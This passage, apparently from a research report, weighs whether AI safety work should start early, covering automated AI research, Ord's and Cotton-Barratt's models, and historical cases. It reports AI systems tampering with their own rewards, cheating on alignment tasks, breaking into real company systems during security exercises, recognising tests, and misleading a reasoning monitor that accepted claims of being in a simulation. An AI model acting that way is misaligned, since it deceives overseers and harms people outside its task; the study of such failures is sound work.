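Waiting may help with AI problems because AI itself may become a better research tool. In the first of two reports called *Research acceleration* (September and November 2026), OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and it points out that such a system could also do safety research. If it succeeds, someone who sets a fifty-year problem aside for two years may then have far more help than ten researchers could have given.

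In its November report, OpenAI estimated how often its agents finish research tasks without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate doubled from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. The success rate also varied by kind of work, from 79% for watching training runs for problems to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that the mix of tasks had changed, so some of the improvement may come from researchers choosing better tasks for the agents.

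In September 2026 the rival company Anthropic made a similar estimate in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Its AI model, Claude, led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from about 1% early in the year. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a broad instruction, under human supervision. The estimate relies partly on ratings by Claude, and KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that Claude was not fully autonomous in any part of the work.

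Some effect on the speed of progress appeared before 2028. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) puts Anthropic's progress at 1.9 times the historical rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR thought help from AI probably explained most of the increase. The assessment was not a controlled experiment, though, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

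AI is still much weaker at some parts of research than at others. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, has tested models on its own staff's work. An early attempt failed every task. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the leading models averaged 65% by October 2026. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its staff on any task. In research, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

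That last weakness is a particular problem for anyone who plans to leave safety research to AI. If the models cannot recognise better work, people have to check their output, and some subjects are much easier to check than others. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released mathematical results from one of its models. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. People or proof-checking software can check a proof line by line, but no comparable procedure can settle whether a very capable AI system will keep behaving well once it has more power.

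The agents' weaknesses may not last. OpenAI's researchers complained about their agents' judgement, and credited people with the ideas they sampled from the work on GPT-6 Astra. For the next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said an AI agent had helped produce some of the key insights. At Anthropic, Claude led almost none of the research in early 2026, which was a poor guide to how much it would lead by August.

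### Faster help and a nearer deadline

Even very fast AI researchers might speed up progress less than people expect. In its September report, OpenAI said that the tasks hardest to automate would take up more of its researchers' time and become the bottlenecks, and that computing power also limited progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* contains a guess that making research labour five times as fast would only double the overall pace of AI progress. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) found in *Science at the Frontier* that reading and writing accounted for more than half of the average academic scientist's scientific messages to ChatGPT. Help with those tasks may have little effect if running experiments is the slow part of the work.

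AI safety has a further difficulty because the AI progress that would help with the research also brings the danger closer, whereas faster computers only shorten the scientist's calculation. If AI companies keep going at 1.9 times the old pace, ten years of progress will take a little over five, so a problem that was ten years away will be a little over five years away. Waiting for better tools only helps if AI speeds up safety research by more than it speeds up the arrival of the problem.

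Companies can influence this through the work they give their AI. In a sample week in July 2026, Anthropic spent about 6% of its research computing power on safety. For research that AI carried out itself, the share was 12%. KSL reports that the company called these figures conservative because work that helped safety and capability equally was counted as capability work. But if a company uses most of its new research labour to build more capable systems, the deadline is likely to approach faster than the solution. OpenAI wrote in September that it could not assume safety would keep pace, and that more capable systems could become harder to monitor.

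This is less of a worry for distant problems that do not come from AI progress, or that will arrive long after AI can do good research. If AI can do excellent research by 2035, people facing a problem in 2076 will have had about forty years of its help. The case for waiting gets stronger as the gap between those two dates grows.

### Which problems can people leave to AI?

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, of the research group Forethought, examined this question in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They argue that AI able to speed up research could produce a century's worth of new technology in a few years. People would then have to make decisions in quick succession about new weapons, dictators who rely on AI, claims to resources in space and the moral standing of digital beings.

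They think people can leave some of these decisions until AI can help with them. Waiting makes sense when the problem will arise after good AI advice is available and nobody has to make a lasting choice before then. It doesn't work when the problem arrives before the help does, or when the chance to act disappears early. For example, countries might agree to share power while none of them knows which will lead in AI. Once one country is clearly ahead, it will have much less reason to sign.

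On this argument, the order of events matters more than how far off they are. For example, future AI might help scientists work out which AI systems have experiences of their own, so people could reasonably leave much of that science until later. But if companies have built whole industries on such systems by then, governments may find it very hard to give those systems any protection. People might therefore need to discuss legal protections before they understand the science.

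One research job that people cannot leave entirely to AI systems is making sure that those systems can be trusted. A company that asks an AI system to check the system's own goals has no good reason to believe the answer unless the company has already solved part of that problem.

Dai also replied to Hanson that some work may be slow whatever tools people have. To Dai, the safest ways of aligning AI, or giving it the goals people intend, seemed to require answers to hard philosophical questions. Finding those answers might take a century or more even if people started immediately, so a clear warning ten years ahead would come much too late. Hanson doubted the answers would be much use and still preferred to wait for real systems. Dai asked why philosophy could not be done alongside that later work.

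Nobody knows how long the philosophy would take, and if it would take very long, starting early may not help. Suppose a problem is fifty years away and people can expect a clear warning ten years before it arrives. A question that takes five years to answer can wait for the warning, while one that takes three hundred years will not be answered in time even if work starts now, unless AI speeds it up. Starting now makes the difference for questions that take between ten and fifty years. Philosophers have argued about what makes a life go well for more than two thousand years, so some of Dai's questions may take too long to answer even with an early start.

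AI could shorten that time, which would weaken Dai's argument. But philosophers have no equivalent of a proof checker, so people may need years to decide whether an AI system's answer is right. In that case philosophy would resemble the 30 months of slow work in the ten-year project, and people could usefully begin it while they wait for better tools.

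## Which work is worth doing decades early?

In a 2014 analysis for the Global Priorities Project, a research group in Oxford, Toby Ord tried to determine which kinds of work on a distant problem should come first and which could be left until later. He was writing about dangers that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its future, and he expected people to work on them for decades.

### Ord's five effects

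Ord's reason for waiting is nearsightedness: it is hard to see years ahead which work will matter. He imagines someone who spends ten years trying to make self-improving AI safer. She may then find that AI was not the greatest danger, that a different part of AI mattered more, that ordinary AI researchers would have solved her problem anyway, or that the world needed better laws more than better software. Nobody could blame her for failing to predict this, but she would have achieved more by starting once she could see the problem clearly.

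He weighs four other effects against nearsightedness. One is *course setting*, which means checking whether people are working on the right things and redirecting them if they are not. If a charity is training the wrong specialists, discovering this in its second year rather than its twentieth saves it eighteen years of wasted work.

*Self-improvement* means gaining skills or influence that last. Someone who learns statistics at 25 can use it for forty years, compared with perhaps only five for someone who learns it at 60. Organisations can improve too, for example by making themselves less likely to collapse.

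*Growth* means turning an hour of work today into more hours later. Saving money does this, as Hanson pointed out. Recruiting can do better, and Ord thought one early hour of it might produce a hundred hours of work later. But growth slows once the people most likely to join have joined, and a movement that recruits too quickly may lose its original values or fall apart.

*Serial depth* is the number of steps that people must do one after another. Builders cannot put up the tenth floor of a skyscraper before the ninth. If a research problem has six such steps and each takes four years, it will take 24 years however many researchers join. Ord was least sure of this effect, because the business examples he knew of needed a head start of a couple of years at most. Some technical work needs longer. NIST, for example, spent eight years producing its first post-quantum cryptography standards.

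Ord concluded that people should spend more of the next decade on course setting, self-improvement and growth, and leave more of the research on particular dangers until later. Money, trained people and political influence are less vulnerable to poor foresight, because people can move them to whichever problem turns out to matter. He guessed, without offering data, that specific research done early might be worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later, while early work on growth or course setting might produce ten times as much value. If both guesses are on the same scale, an hour of early recruiting could be worth more than a hundred hours of early research.

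Ord did make exceptions. Some early research may be necessary to find out whether a danger is credible and which parts of it matter. Early results can also make a subject respectable enough for universities to take up, and they help with fundraising and recruiting, since people lose interest in a cause that stays abstract for years. In all these cases, Ord values the research for the direction or growth it brings, so the work would be worthwhile even if its results turned out to be useless.

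He argued for delay partly because later researchers would have better tools, and this has proved right for at least one task. According to OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Agents Surpass Humans in Alignment Research* (2026), agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 did far better than human researchers on an alignment problem, closing 97% of the measured performance gap. The agents also found ways to cheat, so people still had to check their work.

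Ord's advice also depended on when human-level AI would arrive. He relied on Müller and Bostrom's survey, which put it 25 to 35 years away. If Lifland and colleagues are right about 2027, the most important date was only 13 years away in 2014. Money invested at 3% a year doubles in about 23 years but grows by only 47% in 13. On a short timeline, growth has less time to compound and early research suffers less from nearsightedness, so both of Ord's guesses become too extreme.

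### Nuclear safety lessons in the year 1000

Growth often happens through field building, which Hanson compared to preparing for nuclear war in the year 1000. He told AI Impacts that it would be "crazy" to start building a field when the time left is ten times what building it would take.

Hanson's test is sensible, but a fifty-year problem passes it. Suppose a field starts with 50 people and grows by 20% a year until it reaches 5,000 and has nobody left to recruit. That takes about 25 years. The 945 years between 1000 and the first atomic bomb are 38 times as long. Fifty years is only twice as long, and even a century, his own minimum for human-level AI, is only four times as long.

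Starting too early can still be expensive. If the founders recruit as fast as they can, they will have 5,000 people after 25 years and will then pay them for another 25 before the problem arrives, a total of 125,000 years of salary. They could instead stay at 50 people for the first 25 years, which costs 1,250 years of salary, and then start recruiting. But if they misjudge the date and leave themselves only 15 years to grow, they will have about 770 people when they need 5,000.

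A field also needs something to teach. In the year 1000, nobody could have taught nuclear safety, because nobody knew that atoms had nuclei. Whether people can usefully build a field for a distant AI problem therefore depends partly on whether they can learn anything about it before they know how the AI will work.

### Problems that many kinds of mind might share

Scott Alexander argued in a 2015 essay on his blog Slate Star Codex that some AI problems can usefully be worked on decades early. Many of his readers accepted that AI would one day be far more capable than people, and that human survival would then depend on its goals, but they saw no point in working on the problem yet. They compared it to trying to prevent computer hacking in 1945, when Alan Turing might have suggested locking the punch cards in a box so that German spies could not read them.

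Alexander replied that the early work was mostly philosophy, not engineering. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Some problems affect every mind of a broad kind, such as every mind that learns from rewards.
2. Advanced AI will probably belong to at least one of these kinds.
3. Therefore people can study some of its problems before anyone knows its design.

He compared this to space travel. Nobody can build a ship that goes even half the speed of light, but physicists already know that the speed of light will be the main obstacle to going faster.

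He also gave three reasons not to leave the work to later researchers, who will know more. Tests on weaker AI might mislead them. AI might go from human level to far beyond it within days or months, which would leave no time for research. The problems might also be hard. Philosophers had been thinking about one of his examples for 345 years, while according to the survey, AI researchers had about 25 years. Even so, he was only about 50% confident that useful research was possible in 2015.

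The comparison with Turing is fair for detailed solutions, since a locked box doesn't protect a computer on the internet, but it is less fair for general principles. In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key, and engineers still design encryption that way. Turing could not have written today's security software, but he could have advised people to limit who has access to a machine.

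Alexander's three examples were wireheading, decision theory and AI that takes orders literally. The AI systems of 2025 and 2026 provide a first chance to check them.

### Wireheading

When surgeons put electrodes into certain parts of the brain, patients who control the current with a button may press it thousands of times an hour and lose interest in everything else. Alexander thought AI that learns from rewards would have the same weakness. An AI built to cure cancer might change its own count of cured patients to the highest number its memory could hold. It might then take over the world's computers to store a higher number.

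Researchers now distinguish wireheading from other kinds of *reward hacking*, which means getting a reward without doing the intended task. A student who memorises past exam papers is exploiting a weakness in the exam, but one who changes the marks in the teacher's book is wireheading. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, show why the second student is hard to discourage. If a model can always give itself the top mark of 1, and honest work earns at most *r*, cheating is better by at least

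1 − *r*

This is true however much the model's training counts future rewards, because it can cheat again next time.

They tested this on two small language models. When one model's reward for summarising news articles was the mark it gave itself, the reward rose to about 0.95 out of 1, but the real quality of its summaries stayed around 0.05. With an outside marker, quality was about 0.20. Some of the gap between the model's marks and the real quality was overconfidence, since models overrated their summaries by about 0.55 even when their marks didn't affect the reward, compared with 0.92 when they did.

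Alexander had thought that even human-level AI might be unable to reach its own reward, but these small models reached theirs because the experimenters gave them an easy way to do it.

Larger models cheat in more elaborate ways. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic researchers deliberately trained a large model on 80 sets of tasks that it could cheat on. It became willing to tamper with its own reward, and in simulations it attacked other organisations' computers to get the answers to a test. But it behaved well when there was no obvious grader, and the researchers found no sign that it was trying to preserve itself or gain rewards beyond its current task. AI has now changed its own score, as in Alexander's story, but it has not tried to take over the world's computers to get a higher one.

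Ordinary training can push models in the same direction. In one test from *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a user asked a model for a random odd number, but stray text suggested that a grader would reward even ones, and the model answered "4".

To measure how much a model works for its grader, researchers trained two copies of it on invented documents. One copy learned that graders reward a certain style of code and that somebody else, such as the user, prefers the opposite. The other copy learned the reverse. A larger difference between the copies, in the direction of what each had learned graders reward, meant that the model was working more for the grader. The researchers repeated this at several stages of training one of OpenAI's models, and the difference tended to grow. In a later version, whether the model kept a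 promise depended heavily on what it had learned the grader rewarded.

Alexander's warning about rewards was right, but there is weaker evidence that early work on the problem helped. Qi and colleagues write that the industry still has no general solution to reward hacking. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a study from OpenAI, warns that reward hacking may become more common as models learn more sophisticated tricks. Africa and Ting suggest keeping the grading separate from the model being graded. A philosopher could have recommended this in 2015, and Africa and Ting doubt it will be enough for models that know their grades affect what people do with them.

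Engineers would also have run into wireheading without philosophers. Alexander recalled a program that generated code partly at random and kept combining the pieces that scored best, until it produced code that changed its own score to an absurdly high number. Wireheading was therefore already partly a concrete problem when he wrote about it, and Hanson thinks people should start work on a problem when it becomes concrete.

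### Decision theory

Blaise Pascal argued that people should believe in God even if God is very unlikely to exist, because believing requires little sacrifice and hell is infinitely bad. Most people are unmoved by this argument, but Alexander worried that it might persuade an AI that made decisions by multiplying the size of each outcome by its probability.

Suppose a stranger threatens to kill a hundred billion billion people unless an AI hands over a power station, and the AI thinks the threat has a one-in-a-billion chance of being real. The expected loss is a hundred billion lives, more than ten times the world's population, so the AI hands over the power station. If it had refused, the stranger could have threatened to kill even more people.

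Recent tests of AI decision-making mostly use a different puzzle, called Newcomb's problem. A player can take both of two boxes or only the second. The first contains $1,000. An accurate predictor has put $1 million in the second if it expected the player to take only that box, and nothing if it expected the player to take both. In an informal test in early 2026, *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder*, seven leading models all took only the second box.

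The tester then replaced the $1 million with $1,001. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, taking one box earns $991 on average and taking both earns $1,010. Two models switched to taking both. Another, Grok, did the same calculation but still took one box. A model that chooses against its own calculation might also ignore an absurd threat, but this test did not include one.

A larger test, DTBench, has 407 questions with correct answers. According to Epoch AI, it covers problems like Newcomb's, so it does not test Alexander's worry either.

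Training can change how a model answers such puzzles. In *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas*, researchers rewarded a model for its choices in games against copies of itself. The model became 3.4 times as likely to endorse causal decision theory, which considers only what a choice causes and so recommends taking both boxes. The puzzles for these experiments came from philosophers' early work, but nobody yet knows whether the danger Alexander described is real.

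### Orders that AI takes literally

Alexander called his third example the evil genie effect. An AI told to bring peace to the world might kill everyone, because dead people do not fight. He thought nobody could write an order precise enough to prevent this.

Today's language models usually understand what people mean. The model that answered "4" had not misunderstood the request for an odd number. Someone who had spent the years since 2015 trying to write human ethics as formal rules would probably have produced something today's models do not need, which is the kind of waste Ord warned about.

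But Alexander also said that understanding would not be enough, because engineers would still have to make AI do what people meant. This claim has held up much better. In 2026 Anthropic investigated four incidents in which its models broke into real computer systems during security exercises. The company had told the models they had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had connected them to the internet. Nobody had told them which systems were off limits.

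One model recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, partly because the fictional target had the same name. When Anthropic reran parts of the exercise with added hints that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Anthropic blamed recklessness and a tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way allowed the task to continue. It found no sign that the models had any goal beyond the exercise.

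### Good behaviour in tests

Alexander's main reason not to wait was another early worry, which Nick Bostrom named the "treacherous turn." While people can still switch off an AI that is trying to cure cancer, its best option is to develop drugs, because people will support that. Once nobody can stop it, it may do something terrible instead, and people who had tested only the weaker version would get no warning.

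Models have since become harder to test, partly because they can often detect that they are being tested. The system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's report on the model's abilities and risks, gives an example (quoted in Willison, 2025). Anthropic put the model in simulated situations where it could blackmail or kill someone, but did not publish the full results because the model's responses often identified the situation as a test.

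Tests can also miss dangerous behaviour that a model is not hiding. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 behaved roughly as well in tests as an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8. The company later discovered that Mythos 5 was responsible for the most worrying of the four incidents. It admitted that its pre-release checks had given no warning of anything so severe. In a later system card, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned AI from "very low" to "low".

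None of the four incidents was a treacherous turn, because the models did not conceal what they had done and people could still stop them. Bostrom and Alexander were right that good test results can mislead, but nobody can check the rest of their prediction until there is an AI that people cannot stop.

Other early thinkers proposed keeping AI in a "box", cut off from the outside world. One of Alexander's readers thought this would be safe, because programmers could read a record of the AI's thoughts and see whether it was trying to deceive them. Another asked what would happen if checking the thoughts took more time than the AI saved.

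Anthropic's four incidents partly tested both ideas. The company believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended, so boxing still looks useful if people set up the box correctly. Reading the AI's written reasoning worked less well. Anthropic tried out new monitoring software that does this, and the software would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's repeated statements that it was in a simulation.

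### Leo Szilard and the atomic bomb

Ten years is a short record, so it helps to look at older technologies. In 2015 Katja Grace, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), studied two cases that people often cite as successful early action. She looked in them for features that critics thought made AI safety work unpromising, such as acting fifteen or more years ahead, facing an unfamiliar danger, and having little support from leading scientists.

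In 1933, for example, the physicist Leo Szilard realised that if a particle hitting an atom released two more particles, each could hit another atom and start a chain reaction. He patented the idea in 1934, eleven years before the first atomic bomb. According to AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks* (2016), he persuaded the British navy in 1936 to keep the patent secret, and warned that the process could produce bombs thousands of times more powerful than existing ones.

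Szilard was right about the bomb but did not know how to make one. Nobody had yet discovered nuclear fission, the splitting of atoms on which the bomb depends, so he searched for an element that would work. He recalls in *The Intellectual Migration* that he gave up after experiments on the metal indium and wrote to the navy to withdraw the patent. In January 1939, before his letter arrived, he heard that scientists in Germany had discovered fission.

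Szilard's years of thinking then became useful. The historian Spencer Weart writes that Szilard alone had been concentrating on nuclear energy and secrecy for more than five years. He quickly began asking other physicists not to publish results that might help Germany build a bomb. Many agreed, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie in France refused, and the paper he published led several countries to start weapons programmes. *Scientists with a secret* reports that physicists' self-censorship took more than a year from the spring of 1939 to become fairly complete.

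Szilard achieved less than his reputation suggests. MIRI's *New report* (2015) gives Grace's conclusions:

| What Szilard did | Years before the first bomb | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Patented the chain reaction | 11 | Neither kept the technology secret nor interested the military |
| Asked physicists to keep results secret | 5 to 6 | Probably slowed Germany, which was far behind for other reasons |
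| Warned President Roosevelt, with Albert Einstein | 6 | Led to a committee that does not seem to have sped up the American bomb |

This fits Ord's analysis fairly well. The patent was specific early work, and it achieved almost nothing. Szilard's preparation helped him more, because he understood what fission meant as soon as he heard of it. But he lacked political influence, one of the general resources that Ord wanted people to build up early. Langosco (2022), in *Linkpost*, reviews a later report on how Szilard and other scientists failed to affect decisions about the bomb, and agrees that people who want influence need to understand the institutions they deal with.

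H. G. Wells's 1914 novel *The World Set Free* described atomic bombs 31 years before anyone built one. But his bombs were small and burned forever, so a government that prepared for them would have prepared for the wrong weapon. It would still have had reason to think about how countries could avoid an atomic war.

A single historical case is limited evidence. Ord (2022) warned in a later study of the atomic bomb that how a technology develops depends partly on chance and might go differently a second time.

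### The Asilomar conference

Grace's other case began in 1972, when Paul Berg and colleagues at Stanford joined DNA from a virus that causes cancer to DNA from a common gut bacterium. They planned to put the new DNA into living bacteria next, but Berg stopped after another scientist objected that the bacteria might be dangerous. A year later, new methods made it much easier to combine DNA from different species. In July 1974 a committee led by Berg called for a pause in some experiments, and every laboratory complied. In February 1975 scientists met at Asilomar in California, where they agreed to end the pause and recommended safety rules.

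Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, found that Asilomar was not an example of planning ahead, though people sometimes cite it as one. The dangers came from experiments that scientists could already do, and the organisers had at most three years' warning. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, told her that they had spent little time on risks even five years away and that he knew of nobody who had predicted the new methods.

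The dangers turned out to be almost non-existent. The conference made laboratories generally safer and probably helped scientists avoid government regulation, though it is unclear whether avoiding regulation was good for everyone else. Baltimore thought the worry about engineered germs had also drawn attention away from natural ones, which are probably still more effective weapons.

Asilomar therefore supports Hanson in one respect, because scientists organised a worldwide pause soon after they saw a concrete problem. But it does not show that a late response would have been enough against a real danger. The bacteria that the scientists had weakened for safety were hardier than they believed. Grace also points out how little ordinary precautions might achieve. If a germ escapes about once a month, better procedures that halve the chance are a real improvement when the germ causes stomach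 aches, but they only delay the disaster by about a month when the germ destroys civilisation.

The scientists did benefit from some earlier work, although none of it was about combining DNA. Many of them had read about the ethics of genetic engineering, and a conference on the risks of tumour viruses had been held at Asilomar about a year and a half before. In 1970 Maxine Singer, who helped to organise the 1975 meeting, had invited Berg to dinner with the ethicist Leon Kass. Kass followed up with recommendations, including writing to a scientific journal about ethical problems. Three years later, Singer helped to write the public letter that led to Berg's committee, though Grace could not tell whether Kass's advice influenced this.

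## How much effort is justified when the date is uncertain?

Funders who decide that some work should start early must still decide how much of it to pay for and which arrival date to prepare for. A donor who thinks human-level AI might come in five years or in fifty cannot prepare fully for both. Several researchers have built mathematical models of this choice. Most of the inputs are guesses, but the models show how much each guess matters.

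### Fewer people can prepare for an early arrival

Owen Cotton-Barratt, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015) that early scenarios deserve more weight than their probability alone would suggest. At the time, almost everyone he knew of thought that AI would probably come late.

The couple with the hedge face a small version of the problem. They may have 10 free Saturdays to prepare if the road comes in four years, and 100 if it comes in twenty-five. An extra Saturday adds a tenth to their preparation in the first case and a hundredth in the second. Because of diminishing returns, that Saturday probably makes more difference if the road comes early. They might sensibly spend it on a fence, which would only be worth having if the road came before the hedge had grown, even though they think the road is more likely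 to come late.

The effect is stronger for AI because other people will start working on the problem later. If human-level AI is fifty years away, later researchers will have decades to work on its dangers, and there will probably be more of them, with more money. If it is ten years away, the people working on those dangers now are a large share of everyone who ever will.

This argument supports research aimed at an early arrival of AI, not being first for its own sake. Someone who does the easiest research this year leaves harder research for the next person. If AI comes late, they will still have added only one person's work to the total research done.

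Cotton-Barratt also asked whether people would neglect early scenarios without such an argument. People are drawn to close, concrete dangers, so too many might focus on early scenarios. But people also hate looking silly, and if an early arrival has a 1% chance, someone who spends twenty years preparing for it will seem to have wasted them 99 times out of 100. He thought the fear of looking silly was probably the stronger tendency.

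### A model of direct work

Cotton-Barratt compared two versions of the same problem. In the AI-soon version, people first have to deal with roughly human-level AI within twenty years. In the AI-later version, they first have to deal with it between twenty and seventy years from now. The value of marginal effort on either version is

value = *p* × *m*

where *p* is the probability of facing that version and *m* is the chance that one extra unit of work solves it.

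To estimate *m*, he assumed that nobody knows even roughly how hard the problem is. Suppose it might take anything from 10 to 100,000 researcher-years, and each tenfold band (10 to 100, 100 to 1,000 and so on) is equally likely to contain the amount of work required. There are four bands, so 100 researcher-years give a 25% chance of success, 1,000 give 50%, and 10,000 give 75%. The chance of success rises with the logarithm of the total work, so each further 25 percentage points takes ten times as much additional work as the last: 900 researcher-years to go from 25% to 50%, then 9,000 to reach 75%.

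When success rises with the logarithm of the total, the effect of one more unit is proportional to one divided by the total. Early work also loses value through nearsightedness, so Cotton-Barratt multiplied by a relevance factor, *n*. If *r* is all the work people will have done by the time they need a solution, then

*m* is proportional to *n* ÷ *r*

Dividing the value of AI-soon work by the value of AI-later work gives

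(*p* soon ÷ *p* later) × (*n* soon ÷ *n* later) × (*r* later ÷ *r* soon)

The last fraction is inverted because an extra unit of work is less valuable when other people do more. Cotton-Barratt collected estimates of each fraction from colleagues at his institute. The last column of the table gives the value at which the two kinds of work would be equally valuable if the other fractions stayed at their medians.

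| Quantity | Estimates | Median | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, soon ÷ later | Eight, from 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| Relevance, soon ÷ later | 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3 | 1.5 | 0.45 |
| Total work, later ÷ soon | 1.4, 5, 10, 20, 30 | 10 | 3.0 |

Multiplying the medians gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so an extra unit of AI-soon work was worth about three times as much as an extra unit of AI-later work, even though the early scenario was less than a quarter as likely.

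Only one individual estimate would reverse this result by itself. The colleague who answered 1.4 for total work expected the later problem to receive hardly more attention than the earlier one, and that figure lowers the answer to 0.46. But combining the lowest figures from every row gives 0.12, and combining the highest gives 153, so two people at the same institute could disagree about the answer by a factor of more than a thousand.

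The assumption of logarithmic returns matters at least as much as the estimates, as Cotton-Barratt acknowledged. If success rose with the square root of total work instead, ten times the resources would make an extra unit of work only about 3.2 times less effective. The ratio of the value of AI-soon work to AI-later work would then be 1.04, almost a tie. With no diminishing returns, the ratio would be 0.33, making AI-later work three times as valuable.

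Uncertainty about how much work other people will do, by contrast, raises the expected value of extra work. Suppose the total might be 10 researcher-years or 1,000, with equal probability, and an extra researcher-year is worth 1 divided by the total. Its expected value is the average of 1/10 and 1/1,000, or about 0.05. That is twenty-five times the 0.002 we would get by using the average total of 505. Almost all of the expected value comes from the case where hardly anyone else helps.

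### When early work attracts more work

The direct model assumes that work done today has no effect on how much other people do later. Cotton-Barratt thought this was wrong, so he built a second model with the opposite assumption, that all future work grows out of past work.

Suppose people have done *h* units of work on a problem so far and the total grows exponentially at a rate *g*, so that after *t* years it will be *h* × e^(*gt*). Someone who adds 1% to the total today will make it 1% larger at every later date, because the extra work attracts more work in the same proportion. Since success depends on the logarithm of the total, a 1% increase adds the same amount to the chance of success whether people need the solution in ten years or sixty.

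The date therefore cancels out, and an extra unit of work is worth more on whichever problem has received less so far:

(*p* soon ÷ *p* later) × (*h* later ÷ *h* soon)

Five colleagues estimated the second fraction at 1, 1.5, 3, 6.5 and 10. The median gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so on this model AI-later work was about one and a half times as valuable. Either of the two highest estimates reverses the result, because the two kinds of work are equally valuable when the fraction is about 4.5.

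Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to be between the two models. The second model overstates the value of AI-later work because growth cannot stay exponential for seventy years. He concluded that neither kind of work was hundreds of times better than the other, so an unusually good opportunity in either could beat a typical one in the other. He thought AI-later work was useful mainly for attracting more people, and he weakly favoured more AI-soon work than anyone was then doing.

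### The same calculation in 2026

Timelines have changed a lot since 2015. Counting from 2026, AI-soon means arrival by 2046, and AI-later means arrival between 2046 and 2096. If the chance of AGI rises steadily between the dates the Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave, their forecasts imply about 33% for AI-soon and 45% for AI-later. The ratio of AI-soon to AI-later is then 0.73 instead of 0.22.

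| Timeline | Probability ratio | Direct model | Growth model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton-Barratt's colleagues, 2015 | 0.22 | 3.3 | 0.66 |
| Expert panel, 2026 | 0.73 | 11 | 2.2 |
| Someone who gives 90% to AI-soon and 10% to AI-later | 9 | 135 | 27 |

AI-soon work is now the better choice under both models, even on the panel's fairly long timeline. Todd found that forecasters have underestimated progress, which suggests that 0.73 may be too low.

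But the table changes only the probabilities and keeps the other estimates from 2015, which is generous to AI-soon work. Much safety research since then has used existing language models, so people may have done more work for an early arrival than for a late one. With the panel's timeline, the growth model favours AI-soon work only if past AI-later work is at least 1.4 times as large as past AI-soon work. If it is half as large, the answer falls to 0.36. The direct model is more robust. It favours AI-soon work unless the later problem will receive slightly less work in total than the earlier one, which seems unlikely because people will have decades longer to work on it and AI to help them.

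For people with very short timelines, twenty years is too late a dividing line between the scenarios. Cotton-Barratt chose it because he thought strategies would differ on either side of it, and said that others could move it. Lifland and colleagues might put it at the end of 2027, since they think there is about a 50% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually everything by then. If the later scenario will still receive ten times as much work, preparing for 2027 is the better choice as long as that work is at least a tenth as relevant as work on the later scenario. A researcher who can improve a company's monitoring software this month may pass that test, but a doctoral student starting a four-year project would finish too late.

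### Is an early success worth as much?

Cotton-Barratt's comparison assumes that preventing a catastrophe is equally valuable no matter when AI arrives. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) questions this. It compares worlds in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045, and considers how good the future would be in each if people avoided losing control of AI.

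The two researchers thought that if powerful AI arrived in 2027, a handful of people would be more likely to seize power, and companies might give the AI a hastily chosen set of values. If it arrived in 2045, China would have more influence, which they expected to mean more concentrated power, and there would be more time for a war or an engineered pandemic to happen first. Each researcher estimated the chance of avoiding each of several such failures and multiplied the estimates. One got 0.21 for 2027, 0.27 for 2035 and 0.14 for 2045, and the other got 0.044, 0.068 and 0.043.

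On these figures, avoiding an AI takeover in 2035 is worth 1.3 to 1.5 times as much as avoiding one in 2027. If the two dates are equally likely, concentrating on 2027 is therefore justified only if someone could reduce the risk by at least 30% to 50% more for that date than for 2035. The researchers called many of their inputs "illegible guesses" and said the ranking might have changed if they had made the estimates on a different day. Even if their estimates are right, the correction is modest and would lower the direct model's answer, using the panel's timeline, from 11 to between 7 and 8.5.

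Forethought argues that the arrival date to plan for depends on who is doing the work. Experienced researchers and policy staff can probably do the most if AI comes early, because they can start today and there are few of them. A donor with a billion dollars needs more time, because nobody can train thousands of researchers or set up dozens of good organisations in a year. Forethought therefore suggests that funders pay more attention to arrival dates around 2035. The effective altruism community, a movement of people who try to do as much good as they can and whose donors fund much AI safety work, has grown by about 10% to 25% a year. Eight more years at that rate would make it two to six times as large.

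By this reasoning, people who aim to improve the future after AI arrives, for example by making coups harder, should look even further ahead. Their work is wasted if people lose control of AI first, and the researchers thought that was less likely on longer timelines.

### How fast should a donor spend?

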